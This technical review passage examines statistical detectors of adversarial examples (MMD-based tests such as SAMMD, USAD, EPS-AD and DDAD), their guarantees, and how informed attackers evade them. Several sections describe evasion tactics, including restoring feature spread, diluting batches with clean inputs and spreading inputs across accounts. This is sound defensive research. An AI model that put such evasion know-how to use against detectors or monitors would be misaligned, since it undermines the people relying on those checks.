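Grouping inputs helps because it combines weak evidence from each one. Suppose that 45% of clean images and 55% of adversarial ones have some feature. A detector that flags an image when it has this feature has false-alarm and miss rates of 45%. If a batch contains 400 independent images, either all clean or all adversarial, flagging the batch when more than half have the feature reduces both error rates to about 2%. However, the result applies only to the batch as a whole, not to individual images.

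*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* already proposed a second stage for finding the individual adversarial inputs in a flagged batch. It gives the classifier an extra output class for adversarial examples and trains it on attacked images. Unlike the batch test, this stage needs examples of attacks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, instead apply MMD to one image at a time. They use the score of an image, which is the gradient of the log probability density and gives the direction of change that most quickly makes the image more typical. A single score is an unreliable sign of an attack, so they perturb the image in various ways and take the expected score, which they estimate with a pre-trained diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). Their detector,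 EPS-AD, computes the MMD between the test image's expected score and those of natural images. They prove that this MMD is larger for adversarial images than for natural ones.

With a batch of one, though, MMD is no longer a comparison of two distributions in any useful sense. For a kernel that gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, the biased estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b=1+a-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}k(x_i,y),$$

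where *y* is the test input and *a* is the average similarity within the reference set, which does not depend on *y*. Ranking images by this number is the same as ranking them by how little they resemble the reference images. EPS-AD is thus an outlier detector, and its strength has to come from the expected scores and the fitted kernel.

The published code computes the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random clean one. This area does not show how many attacks the detector would miss at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it cannot be compared with the power figures for batches.

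A detector for single inputs can still control its false-alarm rate. The defender can take 99 clean images that were not used to build the detector and flag a new image if its value is among the five highest of the 100. A clean image is equally likely to take any rank, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Testing in batches adds power rather than control of false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues, discussing DDAD, call that control a main benefit. They also note that the expected score takes a long time to compute. Zhou and colleagues point out that attacks aimed at diffusion models can defeat this kind of detector.

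### Ranking inputs by their contribution

After an alarm, a defender could examine the inputs that contributed most to the test statistic. Zhou and colleagues show how to split variance discrepancy (VD), the squared difference in feature spread between reference set and batch, into one term per input. Write *V_X* and *V_Y* for the estimated variances of the reference set and the batch, and *a_j* for the average similarity of input *j* to the other inputs in the batch. With a Gaussian kernel the contribution of input *j* is

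$$\frac{1}{m}\,(V_X-V_Y)\,\bigl(V_X-(1-a_j)\bigr).$$

If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the inputs least like the rest of the batch contribute most. For example, if *V_X* is 0.40 and *V_Y* is 0.50, an input with an average similarity of 0.40 to the others contributes 0.02/*m*, and one with an average of 0.70 contributes −0.01/*m*.

This ranking can place clean inputs above adversarial ones. For example, if 80% of a batch is adversarial, and the clean and adversarial inputs form two equally tight clusters some distance apart, the gap between the clusters makes the whole batch more spread out than the reference set. The clean inputs are in the minority and resemble the rest of the batch least, so they rank as the most suspicious. PCD, the other statistic in USAD, also compares each input with the reference set, which may correct the order. Zhou and colleagues propose ranking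 inputs by the two contributions together, but their guarantees cover only whole batches, and they leave a formal analysis of single inputs to future work.

### Why single inputs are hard

There is a general reason to doubt strong claims about single inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a detector as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a budget ε. From any such detector he builds a classifier that never rejects and withstands a budget of ε/2:

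1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If the incoming image is within ε/2 of a clean image, the search must succeed, because the clean image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the clean one and has been accepted by the detector, so the detector must label it correctly. Tramèr proves a similar result in the other direction, so the two tasks are equivalent apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

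The search is far too slow for practical use. The theorem does not rule out robust detection, but it helps to judge whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at 4/255.

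Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against perturbations of L2 size up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. The 12 include a detector from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. According to Tramèr, such claims were inflated mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

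### What the result says about batches

The theorem concerns decisions about single images. A batch test can have a power of 1 without showing whether any particular image is adversarial, so its power implies nothing about robust classification, and the theorem does not limit that power.

Padding a batch with clean images or with copies of a suspicious image does not turn a batch test into a detector for single inputs. One adversarial image among 49 clean ones would make up only 2% of the batch, which would shrink the squared MMD by a factor of 2,500. If the batch contained only copies of one image, the test would flag it even if that image were clean.

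The same proof carries over to batches if the defender wants a guarantee against every possible attack. Suppose a test accepts clean batches and flags every batch altered within 8/255 on which the classifier gets more than 10% of the labels wrong. Given a batch altered by up to 4/255, one could search for an accepted batch within 4/255 of it, and the classifier's labels for that batch would be at least 90% correct. Tramèr gives about 79% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 without extra training data. A worst-case guarantee for batches would therefore also be a breakthrough, unless labelling many images together is much easier than labelling them one by one. None of the kernel tests has such a guarantee. Their power figures are for particular attacks and do not establish how well the tests work against an attacker who knows the test.

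### Results against informed attackers

Gao and colleagues made two sets of images designed to evade the SAMMD test, and report that it still detected both. These images fooled the classifier less often than those from an ordinary attack, which fooled it every time. The rate was 89.08% for the attack that targeted only the test and 61.34% for the one that targeted the test and the classifier together.

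Oddly, the attack did worse against the classifier when it targeted the classifier. This suggests that the combined attack was not well tuned, so a better one might have fooled the classifier more often or evaded the test.

Gao and colleagues argue that SAMMD resists attack because it fits its kernel to part of the incoming data, so an attacker can only prepare for a version with fixed parameters. This makes an attack harder, but the fitting procedure is public and adjusts only three numbers, so an attacker could estimate the result in advance. The protection also requires enough incoming data to fit the kernel. DDAD and USAD lack this protection because they do not refit anything for each batch.

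Zhou and colleagues attacked each of their statistics separately, at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives power against ordinary PGD and against the informed attack.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | informed | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| PCD | ordinary | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
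| PCD | informed | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| USAD | ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | informed | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

VD was the better statistic against ordinary attacks but lost most of its power against an informed one, while PCD lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can restore the normal spread of the features fairly easily, but cannot easily make the images stable under noise while still fooling the classifier.

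With ten images, USAD has far higher power than either of its components. This is possible because each test was run on images made to evade it, and evading both statistics at once is harder. The attack on the combined statistic may also have been less effective than it could have been. The comparison gives no figures for how often the evading images still fooled the classifier, so it is unclear how much success against the classifier the attacker gave up to evade detection.

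All three tests gained power against the informed attacks as the batch grew, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger batches restore detection. This holds if the attack leaves a fixed difference between the distributions, but an attacker who expects larger batches can accept a lower success rate in exchange for a smaller difference, or mix in clean inputs. USAD's power fell to 0.35 when ordinary attacks made up a fifth of a batch of 50, and the informed attack would presumably reduce it further.

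The evidence for DDAD is weaker. Zhang and colleagues say their attack accounts for the entire defence, but the printed procedure raises the MMD along with the classifier's loss, which makes attacked batches easier to flag. If their code does the same, DDAD's robust accuracies do not measure resistance to evasion. This might also explain why so many attacked images in mixed batches failed to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, robust accuracy is close to zero once attacked batches pass the test, so the defence has little margin for error.

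In August 2026, Kaleche reported a test outside image classification, on windows of 200 text embeddings. The attacker altered the shape of the data while trying to hide the change from several simpler statistics, and evaded them all. An MMD test with a bandwidth matched to the change still separated altered from unaltered windows perfectly, even when the attacker also targeted the MMD. Targeting the MMD made the change visible to a covariance check that the attacker had previously evaded. Kaleche notes that the experiment used one optimiser with one computing budget and does not prove that evasion is impossible. It also involved no classifier, so it does not show whether an attack on a classifier could evade such a test.

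### Does evading the test weaken the attack?

Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both argue that it does. They are right for total variation distance, because that distance is an upper bound on the rise in the error rate.

The argument fails for the MMD of a single kernel. A similar bound requires a function in the kernel's feature space that is 1 on misclassified images and 0 on the others. If its norm is *B*, the attack can raise the error rate by at most *B* × MMD. Functions in a Gaussian kernel's feature space are continuous, so none can jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the misclassified region, and there is no finite *B*.

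Even a function that made the change gradually would need a large norm. A function of norm *B* has a slope of at most *B*/σ. A CIFAR-10 perturbation at 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so a function that rises from 0 to 1 over that length needs a norm of at least 10 at a bandwidth of 18. Capping the added error at ten percentage points would then require an MMD below 0.01, or a squared MMD below 0.0001. With the threshold of 2/*n* from the earlier examples, a test on raw pixels would need more than 20,000 images in each sample to enforce that cap, and with 50 images, passing the test would not limit the added error at all.

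A test with a kernel on the classifier's features can similarly miss an attack that swaps the features of two equally common classes, because the swap can leave the overall distribution of features unchanged.

Whether evasion weakens attacks in practice is therefore an empirical question. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 89% or 61%, which is evidence that evasion weakened their attacks. But an evasive attack that succeeds 61% of the time can still do considerable harm. Because they kept only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, the total variation distance was at least 0.61 even at the lowest success rate.

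### Who ran the attacks, and use in practice

In all four studies, the researchers who proposed or recommended the detector also designed the attacks on it. Feng Liu co-wrote the papers on SAMMD, USAD, EPS-AD and DDAD. No one appears to have independently repeated the informed attacks on DDAD or USAD.

This matters because detectors have a poor record once other people attack them. Tramèr notes that later evaluations completely broke many of the detectors on his list. In 2022, Kaya and colleagues published an outside study on generating adversarial examples that evade statistical detectors, which Zhou and colleagues name as an inspiration for their own attack. Kaya's study predates DDAD and USAD, so it could not have tested either.

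There seems to be no published evidence from a deployed system that uses a kernel test against adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues propose using such a test to monitor queries or check third-party training data, and Zhang and colleagues propose using one to clean data before fine-tuning a model.

DDAD processed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one graphics processor, or about a third of a second per batch of 100, so computing time would not be the main obstacle. Collecting a batch can take much longer. At one query per second, the first user in a batch waits more than a minute and a half for an answer. Zhang and colleagues propose smaller batches when traffic is slow, but these are less reliable. A shared queue also dilutes an attacker's inputs with everyone else's. A separate queue for each user would avoid this but would fill more slowly, and an attacker could spread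 the inputs over several accounts.
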